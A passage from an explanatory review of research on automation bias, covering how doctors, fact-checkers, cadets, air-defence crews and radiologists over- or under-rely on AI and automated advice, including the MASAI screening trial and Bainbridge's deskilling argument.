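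The difference appears when the two sources agree. In the original example, where the right answer was 82%, the first doctor estimates 65% and the second estimates 93%. Researchers therefore need cases of both agreement and disagreement to tell which mistake people are making.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried to separate the two in an online fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so that about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding, so participants'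 mistakes are less likely to be due to ignorance of the AI's accuracy.

They still responded too little to the AI's estimates. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI instead of adding their own judgement. Between those limits, their judgement helped. For instance, when the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right about 62% of the time.

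Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute the under-response almost entirely to overconfidence. In their model, participants responded about as strongly to the AI as they should have, but too strongly to their own evidence. The raw answers support this. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. The radiologists, by contrast, gave too little weight to the AI itself.

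The remedy may differ too, because a reviewer who underrates the system needs evidence about it, whereas an overconfident one needs evidence about their own mistakes. However, separating the errors in the fact-checking experiment required further assumptions about how participants formed their private opinions, and this part of the analysis was not in the registered plan either.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was 50%. In the second stage, which compared different arrangements, showing people the AI's estimate reduced three measures of effort by 9–11%. This loss of effort reduced accuracy only modestly, and access to the AI raised accuracy overall, from 68.9% to 72.3%. But following the AI on every statement would have given an accuracy of about 73.3%.

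The best arrangement, which scored 74.9%, let the AI decide the statements on which it was confident and gave people the rest along with its estimate. When people did not see the estimate, the score was 74.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As with the radiologists, people were useful mainly on cases that the AI could not settle, and showing them its estimates for those cases added almost nothing.

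### Danish doctors and the label on a test

Neither of those experiments gave people equally good advice from another source, so the results cannot establish whether people discounted the AI because it was an AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested this more directly in a study of 372 primary care physicians from 21.5% of Denmark's clinics. The physicians read short cases about possible urinary tract infections and made a diagnosis and a treatment decision before and after receiving a test result. Some received the result from an AI and others from an equally accurate dipstick, a common urine test.

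The physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI. Administrative records showed that those who ignored it worked in clinics that used less technology, but their clinical practice and prescribing were otherwise similar to those of the other physicians, so they were not necessarily worse doctors.

Still, the discount may partly reflect familiarity. A physician has seen many dipsticks and may reasonably doubt whether a new tool would be as accurate in the clinic as stated. The study's registration, *AI adoption in primary care* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2025), describes both the patients and the AI tools as hypothetical, so the physicians had no track record to consult.

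The physicians who did use the AI made other mistakes. They overlooked that positive and negative results were not equally informative. For example, a test might give a positive result for 90% of infected patients but also for 40% of uninfected ones. A negative result is then six times as likely in an uninfected patient, but a positive one is only 2.25 times as likely in an infected patient. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises it to 69%. A doctor who assumed that a positive result was as informative as a negative one would estimate 86%, and might prescribe antibiotics that they would have withheld at 69%.

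Like the radiologists, the physicians double counted when they received both the AI's result and another signal that repeated the same information. Huang and colleagues found that these errors together led the physicians to prescribe more antibiotics with the AI. So the same doctors could give the AI too little weight in general and still treat more patients because of it.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

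The Danish result is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the researchers compared the AI with another test, not with a human adviser. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in a 2015 paper on forecasting. Their participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a human forecaster, who in some experiments was the participant. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

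Avoiding a model after it makes an error can be rational, because the error is evidence about its quality. But the participants mistakenly held the model to a stricter standard than the person. If a model errs in 20% of cases and a person in 30%, seeing both fail should not make anyone prefer the person.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the reverse in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. They asked people to make a numerical estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

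The two results are compatible because Logg's participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, whereas many of Dietvorst's had just watched the model err. In Logg's experiments, people preferred an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, but their preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals with forecasting experience gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did.

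People tend to accept algorithms more readily for tasks that seem objective, such as estimating a quantity, than for tasks that seem to call for moral judgement or sympathy. Trust in automated advice also varies between countries.

Many apparent cases of algorithm aversion may just be reluctance to abandon one's own opinion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI recommendations without knowing the process that generated the data. They kept some weight on their first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate than people. To show that this was algorithm aversion, an experimenter would need evidence that participants would have revised their assessments more for an equally good human adviser.

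### Whether people and AI do better together

The radiologists with AI did no better than those without it, while the fact-checkers with AI did better than unaided people but slightly worse than the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone suggests that such results are common. It used 370 measured effects from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, people working with AI did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant difference.

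This comparison is demanding because an AI can improve everyone's work and still fail it, if the AI would have done better alone. The combinations did considerably better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations. This second figure matters more to a hospital that will keep its doctors in charge in any case, while the first matters more to one deciding whether a doctor needs to review an AI's output.

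The results also depended on the task. In decision tasks, combinations did worse than the better party alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. They did better by 0.19 in creative tasks, such as producing text or images, but that gain was not statistically significant, and only about a tenth of the effects came from creative tasks.

Whether the people or the AI performed better alone made a larger difference. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse by 0.54. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising bad advice about it. Organisations commonly add a human reviewer to a system that already outperforms people, which is where the reviewer's overrides are most likely to do harm.

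The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used their model to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking task. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate is for one task with clear right answers and untrained participants, and it assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

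On longer tasks, people can divide the work with a machine in more ways than by accepting or rejecting a single answer. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that worked without AI, teams that used it as an assistant and teams in which it took the lead. The teams assessed whether published findings in quantitative social science are reproducible. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams but did not outperform teams without AI.

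The first comparison is evidence that human direction was valuable, and the second is evidence that AI assistance brought no overall advantage. Neither contradicts the fact-checking results, because reproducing a study involves much more than classifying a statement. A team has to find out what the original researchers did, get their code to run and decide whether a discrepancy matters. The reproduction results may soon be out of date, since they depend on the AI tools the teams used.

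### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the same person

A single habit can lead the same reviewer to trust a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. Suppose a doctor always treats the AI's result as independent, gives it half weight, and starts treatment if the probability of infection exceeds 50%. As before, the prior is 20% and the AI's likelihood ratio is 6.

| Case | Right probability | Doctor's probability | Error |
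|---|---|---|---|
| The examination is uninformative and the AI's result is independent | 60% | 38% | Fails to treat when the evidence supports it |
| The examination has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the AI's result only repeats it | 43% | 65% | Treats when the evidence does not support it |

In the first case, the doctor gives useful advice too little weight. In the second, even half weight is too much, because the advice adds nothing to what the doctor already knows. Telling this doctor to trust the AI more would fix the first case, since full weight gives the right answer of 60%, but it would make the second worse by raising the doctor's estimate from 65% to 82%.

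The radiologists seem to have had a similar problem. On average they gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, yet they followed it in the wrong direction when its estimate was uncertain. Experiments with planted errors have also found that physicians can follow wrong advice, despite the Danish doctors' scepticism.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests that people who are more confident in their first assessment give it more weight. This is sensible if they are confident when they are right. If their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, they will reject good advice when they are confident but wrong, and accept bad advice when they are right but unsure.

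The fact-checkers gave their own evidence too much weight, but they also gathered less of it when the AI seemed certain. A reviewer may therefore stop looking for contrary evidence because the system seems certain, and then overrule it based on a hasty first impression.

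## How reliance on automated advice differs between countries and professions

Many of the experiments described so far tested people from one country or one line of work, such as American crowdworkers or Danish doctors. Whether the results apply to other reviewers depends partly on culture, which can mean at least three things here. National attitudes are the views of technology common in a country. Professional norms are the habits people acquire by training for a job and working with others who do it. Operating doctrine is an organisation's instructions for using a system, including the default settings and the drills operators practise.

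Researchers have studied national attitudes mainly through opinion surveys, professional norms by giving two groups the same task, and doctrine by comparing accident histories. Knowing which of the three explains a failure matters because an organisation can rewrite its doctrine but can do little about national attitudes.

### A nine-country experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final journal version 2024) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city-dwellers.

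Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with some identifying features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

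Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn compared this rate with an index of each person's familiarity with AI, experience using it and knowledge about it. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted switching rate rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge are better calibrated.

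The fall in switching at the top of the index is less certain than the rise before it. The published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people a stronger AI background went with more switching. The 16% seems to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, roughly the highest score in the sample, the same coefficients give about 19%. The sample also included very few experts, with only 25 people answering both knowledge questions fully correctly.

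Switching rates alone do not show whether people were right to switch. Among participants who did poorly in the practice rounds, about half of the switches by those with the weakest AI background were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70% for those with the strongest background. This suggests that knowing about AI may help people distinguish good advice from bad.

The experiment provides little evidence about national differences, even though its participants came from nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for each participant's country so that national differences would not distort the other results, but they did not compare switching rates between countries.

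### Trust in 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) compared countries by asking people about their attitudes, but did not test their behaviour. The University of Melbourne ran the survey with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, and 48,340 people in 47 countries completed it between November 2024 and January 2025. It defined trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output or to share information with it. By this measure, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, with 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. The figure reached 79% in Nigeria and was lowest in Finland and Japan, at between 25% and 28%.

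The questions concerned healthcare AI, AI in human resources, generative AI or AI in general, and a person can be willing to rely on such systems and still check a doubtful output. The answers therefore don't show that Nigerian reviewers make three times as many commission errors as Finnish ones. Trust correlated with how often people used AI (r = 0.48), but this accounts for only about 23% of the variation in use, and frequent users are not necessarily careless.

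Attitudes and behaviour can move in opposite directions. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, while use of AI at work increased. In the 2025 report, two in three employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, although fewer than half of people said they were willing to trust AI. People who doubt a system may still skip checking its output when the check takes too long.

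The national figures also partly reflect who answered the survey. Younger people, university graduates and people with AI training reported more trust, and half of the respondents in emerging economies had some AI training, compared with 32% in advanced ones. Gillespie and colleagues aimed for representative samples, but in three countries their respondents were more urban than the population. The survey was online, so it missed people who are not online, and they are probably more common in poorer countries.

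### Power distance

One common explanation for national differences uses a broad scale such as power distance, which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede popularised. Power distance measures how far the less powerful members of a society accept that power is unequal. The argument is that people who defer to their superiors will also defer to machines.

The trust survey only partly supports a link between power distance and trust in AI. India and China score high on Hofstede's power-distance scale and were among the most trusting of the 47 countries. But Norway and Israel score low, and more than half of their respondents were willing to trust AI, while France scores fairly high and was among the five least trusting countries. Emerging economies also tend to have higher power-distance scores, so income, age or experience with AI might explain any overall correlation.

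The argument also has a gap, because a scale about bosses and subordinates doesn't show whether a machine is more like a boss or a subordinate. A junior official might follow a system because the ministry installed it, or override it because the head of the office dislikes it. In both cases the official would be deferring to authority, but the first would lead to accepting wrong advice and the second to rejecting correct advice.

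An experiment with many participants may still cover too few countries to test such a theory. Each country has a single power-distance score, so a nine-country study has only nine data points, and the correlation between power distance and reliance would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A better test would measure each participant's own attitude to authority, give everyone the same cases with randomly right or wrong advice, and compare how often people follow each kind of advice across many countries. Horowitz and Kahn's design does part of this, but until someone makes the comparison, I don't think power distance should guide decisions about who needs more training or supervision.

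### Cadets and the general public

The most direct evidence on professional norms comes from the United States Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets, who did the aircraft task in May 2025, with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. As before, the design crossed the source of the advice (AI or human) with the description of its testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

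The main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Measure | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Average score for trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted for other differences) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
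| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets made fewer than half as many commission errors as the public, by either measure. Their first answers were probably also correct more often, so they had more correct answers that they could have changed to wrong ones. The two groups' trust scores were almost the same, which is another reason not to infer behaviour from surveys.

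Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that the groups rejected good advice equally often. They describe the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the number of trials (516 for the cadets) is about what would be expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 44.4% therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and had nothing to change, which makes it weak evidence about under-reliance.

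The cadets were also more influenced by how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, whereas the public's rates were almost equal (11.7% and 11.4%). Relying more on a well-tested adviser would be sensible in most real settings, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text does, but cadets switched less than the public in both.

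Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training may explain the cadets' results, though they accept that they cannot prove it. Their statistical model gives this explanation little support, since AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The comparison also mixes profession with nationality, because the cadets attended an American academy while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets took the test three years after the public sample, when ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The academy also selects its students, who may have been more careful before they arrived. Testing cadets when they enter and again when they graduate would help separate the effects of selection and training.

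### Patriot and Aegis

Employers can instruct people to trust a system more or less, whatever habits those people bring to the job. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army and Navy use similar air-defence systems. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Both can leave identification and firing to people, recommend targets for people to approve, or fire automatically unless a person stops them.

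Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave operators another reason to trust it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* lists these engagements among the most tragic consequences of the bias. However, a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures. Kahn and colleagues report that the review faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software, which did not suit the mission. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode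 and a person approved an attack on a target the system had misidentified, so human approval did not stop the error.

The low base rate of hostile aircraft may have been part of the problem. Iraq's air force hardly flew in 2003, so almost every aircraft in the sky was friendly. Suppose 1 aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, and a system labels every hostile aircraft correctly but mislabels 1 friendly aircraft in 200 as hostile. It will then label about five friendly aircraft as hostile for every real enemy. Habitually trusting the label could work well against missiles but be disastrous in these conditions.

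The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a target on Aegis, even in automatic mode, and a training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. Unlike the Patriot operators, who had accepted wrong output, the crew failed to use correct output. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark*, another American ship, the year before.

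### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft manufacturers make a similar choice when they design flight controls. Airbus normally sets hard limits, so the computer blocks commands that would damage the aircraft or make it lose control. Boeing's limits are soft, so the pilot gets a warning but can still exceed them. Hard limits prevent harmful overrides but also useful ones, such as an emergency manoeuvre outside the normal limits.

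Airbus's approach relies on automated protections that can fail. In 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, causing the autopilot to disconnect and the usual protection against stalling to stop working. The crew put the aircraft into a stall, apparently without recognising it despite the stall warnings, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues blame a confusing number of alerts as well as human error, and mention the concern that automation had made pilots too dependent on it. Boeing's approach requires pilots to understand the systems they may need to override, and a lack of that understanding was a problem in the 737 MAX crashes.

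Both manufacturers have good overall safety records, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that either philosophy can work if the company applies it consistently and explains it clearly. Their conclusion is plausible, but a few crashes are not enough evidence to establish it.

### The limits of paired cases

Investigators study these cases because they ended in disaster. Nobody has a count of how often Patriot crews rightly trusted the system or Aegis crews rightly overruled it, so the cases cannot provide error rates for either doctrine. The cases also differ in much more than doctrine, since a land battery expecting ballistic missiles in 2003 had a different job from a ship fighting at sea in 1988.

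The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it may reflect lessons from it more than what the crew had learned beforehand. The manual also told sailors to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it did not return the correct identification signal and time was short. Doubting the equipment therefore did not always make a crew slower to fire.

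A simulator could provide much better evidence. Researchers could randomly assign trained crews to an automatic or a manual default, show them the same radar tracks, and plant errors in some of the system's labels. They could then count how many friendly aircraft each group shot down and how many real attacks it missed.

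## Whether expertise protects against wrong advice, and whether it lasts

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but the two groups differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. Medical studies allow a cleaner comparison because experimenters can show the same images to novices and experienced specialists. Their results suggest that experience protects people only partly. That protection may also fade once people work with a system every day.

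### Radiologists with different levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the grades came from a new AI system, but the experimenters had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

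| Radiologists | Right grade when the suggestion was right | Right grade when the suggestion was wrong | Wrong suggestions followed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

The last column is 100% minus the one before it. It is an upper limit on how often people followed wrong suggestions, because someone who rejected a wrong suggestion could still have picked a different wrong grade. The first column of figures is also the share of right suggestions that people followed. Inexperienced radiologists therefore followed about 80% of the right suggestions and possibly the same share of the wrong ones, as if they could not tell them apart. Very experienced radiologists followed right suggestions about as often as inexperienced ones but wrong suggestions much less often,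 so their experience did help them tell the two apart. They still graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to follow suggestions that made an image look more suspicious than it was. Dratsch and colleagues measured an average bias score of 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, such mistakes could lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

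A simulated system that makes many errors is useful for measuring how people respond to errors. If only 1 suggestion in 200 had been wrong, all 27 radiologists together would have seen only about five wrong ones. But the experiment cannot measure how much harm a real system would do. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% of the images correctly overall and the very experienced about 71%. If only 5% were wrong and everyone behaved as they did in the experiment, these figures would be 77% and 80%. The gap in overall accuracy would shrink from about 9 percentage points to 3, although inexperienced radiologists would be just as vulnerable whenever the system failed.

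Radiologists might also check a more reliable system less, or take more care when a real patient is involved. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so the 60-point gap for novices combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion* reports a smaller eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. These omission errors by trained professionals fit the attention account of complacency. However, the study had only ten readers and a deliberately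 high number of AI errors, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice.

Part of the problem may be deference to advice in general. *Augmentation or erosion* also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

### Relying less and relying better

An experienced person can avoid wrong advice by recognising it, or simply by giving all advice less weight. Only recognising it is appropriate reliance.

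A common measure of how much people use numerical advice is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that a person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and a computer's estimate is 40%. With a weight of 0.5, the final estimate is 30%, which is above the 25% threshold from the pathology experiment described earlier. With a weight of 0.2, it is 24%, which is below the threshold. The lower weight prevents a commission error if the true figure is 22%, but prevents a useful correction if it is 35%.

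In the experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found that staff with more professional experience relied less on the computer, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. This doesn't establish that experienced staff used the advice better, because relying less on it can help or harm. People who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on the computer more, perhaps because agreeing with it made them surer of the answer. On average, the computer's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the person's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure.

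Küper and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists relied little on AI advice, which limits both the damage from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study similarly gave a fairly accurate AI too little weight. The evidence that novices are more vulnerable to wrong advice is more consistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision-support system disagreed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

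General clinical experience may not protect against wrong advice if the task is outside someone's usual work. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject AI diagnoses and recommendations for 21 fictional patients. The clinicians accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the incorrect ones, even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

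On average, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so they seem to have had some doubts that they did not act on. The study was a pilot with no specialists for comparison, so it cannot show how much specialist expertise would have helped.

### Training in how AI fails

Knowing how language models fail is a different kind of expertise from knowing medicine. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians with both in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

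The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% did. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the other half to a version in which the experimenters had planted serious errors for three of the six patients.

Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. The trial's preprint gives an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones, an adjusted difference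 of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did not affect performance on those patients, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. That loss could be smaller if physicians who noticed an error also became wary of the sound advice.

The trial shows that AI-trained physicians can still follow wrong advice when they are free to ignore it. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Training may give only limited protection because physicians can know that a language model makes mistakes without knowing which of its six answers to distrust. To work that out, they need medical knowledge and time to apply it. The same group has since tested behavioural nudges as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

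### Why screening can improve anyway

Although even specialists can follow wrong advice, the largest trial so far found no sign that AI makes cancer screening worse. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those with scores of 1–9 and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

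Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The table's first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

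| Outcome | Standard reading | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group therefore had higher sensitivity and no more false alarms, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

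The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, which was its aim, but it did not establish that they fell. The 12% reduction emphasised in headlines rests on 82 cases compared with 93, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise just because screening finds more cancers. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have appeared within two years. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening round would have found, in which case earlier treatment might help. Others may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis.

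AI can still improve outcomes when radiologists are prone to automation bias, because gains on many cases can outweigh losses on a few. Suppose an AI marks 90 out of 100 cancers. If the lack of a mark reduces radiologists' sensitivity on the other 10 from 71% to 39%, as in the eye-tracking study, they miss about three extra cancers. The AI makes up for this if it raises their sensitivity on the 90 it marks by more than 3.6 percentage points. If the AI misses 30 cancers instead, radiologists miss nearly 10 extra, and their sensitivity on the remaining 70 must rise by almost 14 points to compensate.

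MASAI also used the AI to allocate radiologists' time. Second readings are most valuable when a mammogram is likely to show cancer, so it can make sense to concentrate them on high-risk images. This part of the benefit doesn't depend on how well an individual radiologist weighs the AI's advice.

The task itself may help, because a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked area. A diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests this may be why 50 physicians in another randomised trial gained little from GPT-4. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not test this explanation, and its confidence interval ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so a modest benefit is possible.

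MASAI is strong evidence about one way of organising screening, but it did not measure how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that less experienced staff might do worse. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a larger trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

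### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

MASAI compared radiologists working with AI against radiologists working without it, but it did not test how well those who used AI could still read mammograms unaided afterwards. This matters because, as Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must watch the system and take over when it fails.

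People keep a skill by using it, and automation removes the routine work that gave them practice. When operators do take over from an automated system, the situation is usually abnormal, so they need more skill than before but have had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems may need more training than manual operators.

Her argument also implies that the problem may appear late. The first people to supervise an automated system learned the job by hand and can draw on that experience for years, but their successors may never have done the manual work. An organisation that tests a system with veteran staff could reasonably conclude that its human backup works, and then lose that backup as the veterans retire.

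Reviewers are in a similar position even if they never have to take over completely, because people usually need to know how to do a task to spot errors in it. As reviewers lose skill, they become less likely to find errors, which makes checking less useful. This can reduce their incentive to check, and checking less gives them even less practice.

Someone who performs poorly without an aid may have lost the skill, may never have learned it, or may be trying less hard. These explanations call for different tests and remedies.

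| Explanation | What has changed | Evidence that would support it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill (deskilling) | The person could once do the task unaided and no longer can | Performance stays low when the person tries hard, then improves with practice | Regular practice without the aid |
| Skill never acquired | The person learned with the aid and never mastered the task | People who learned without the aid do better, and there was no earlier period of good unaided performance | Unaided work during training |
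| Lower effort | The person can still do the task but pays less attention | Performance recovers immediately when the person has a strong reason to try | Better incentives, reminders or more time |

Many of the chatbot users in Shaw and Nave's study accepted wrong answers to questions they could have solved themselves, which is an example of lower effort.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence of possible deskilling in medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. AI that marks possible growths on the screen can raise this rate. In the randomised trials that *Augmentation or erosion* cites, the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it among 685 patients, and 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it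 among 1,058.

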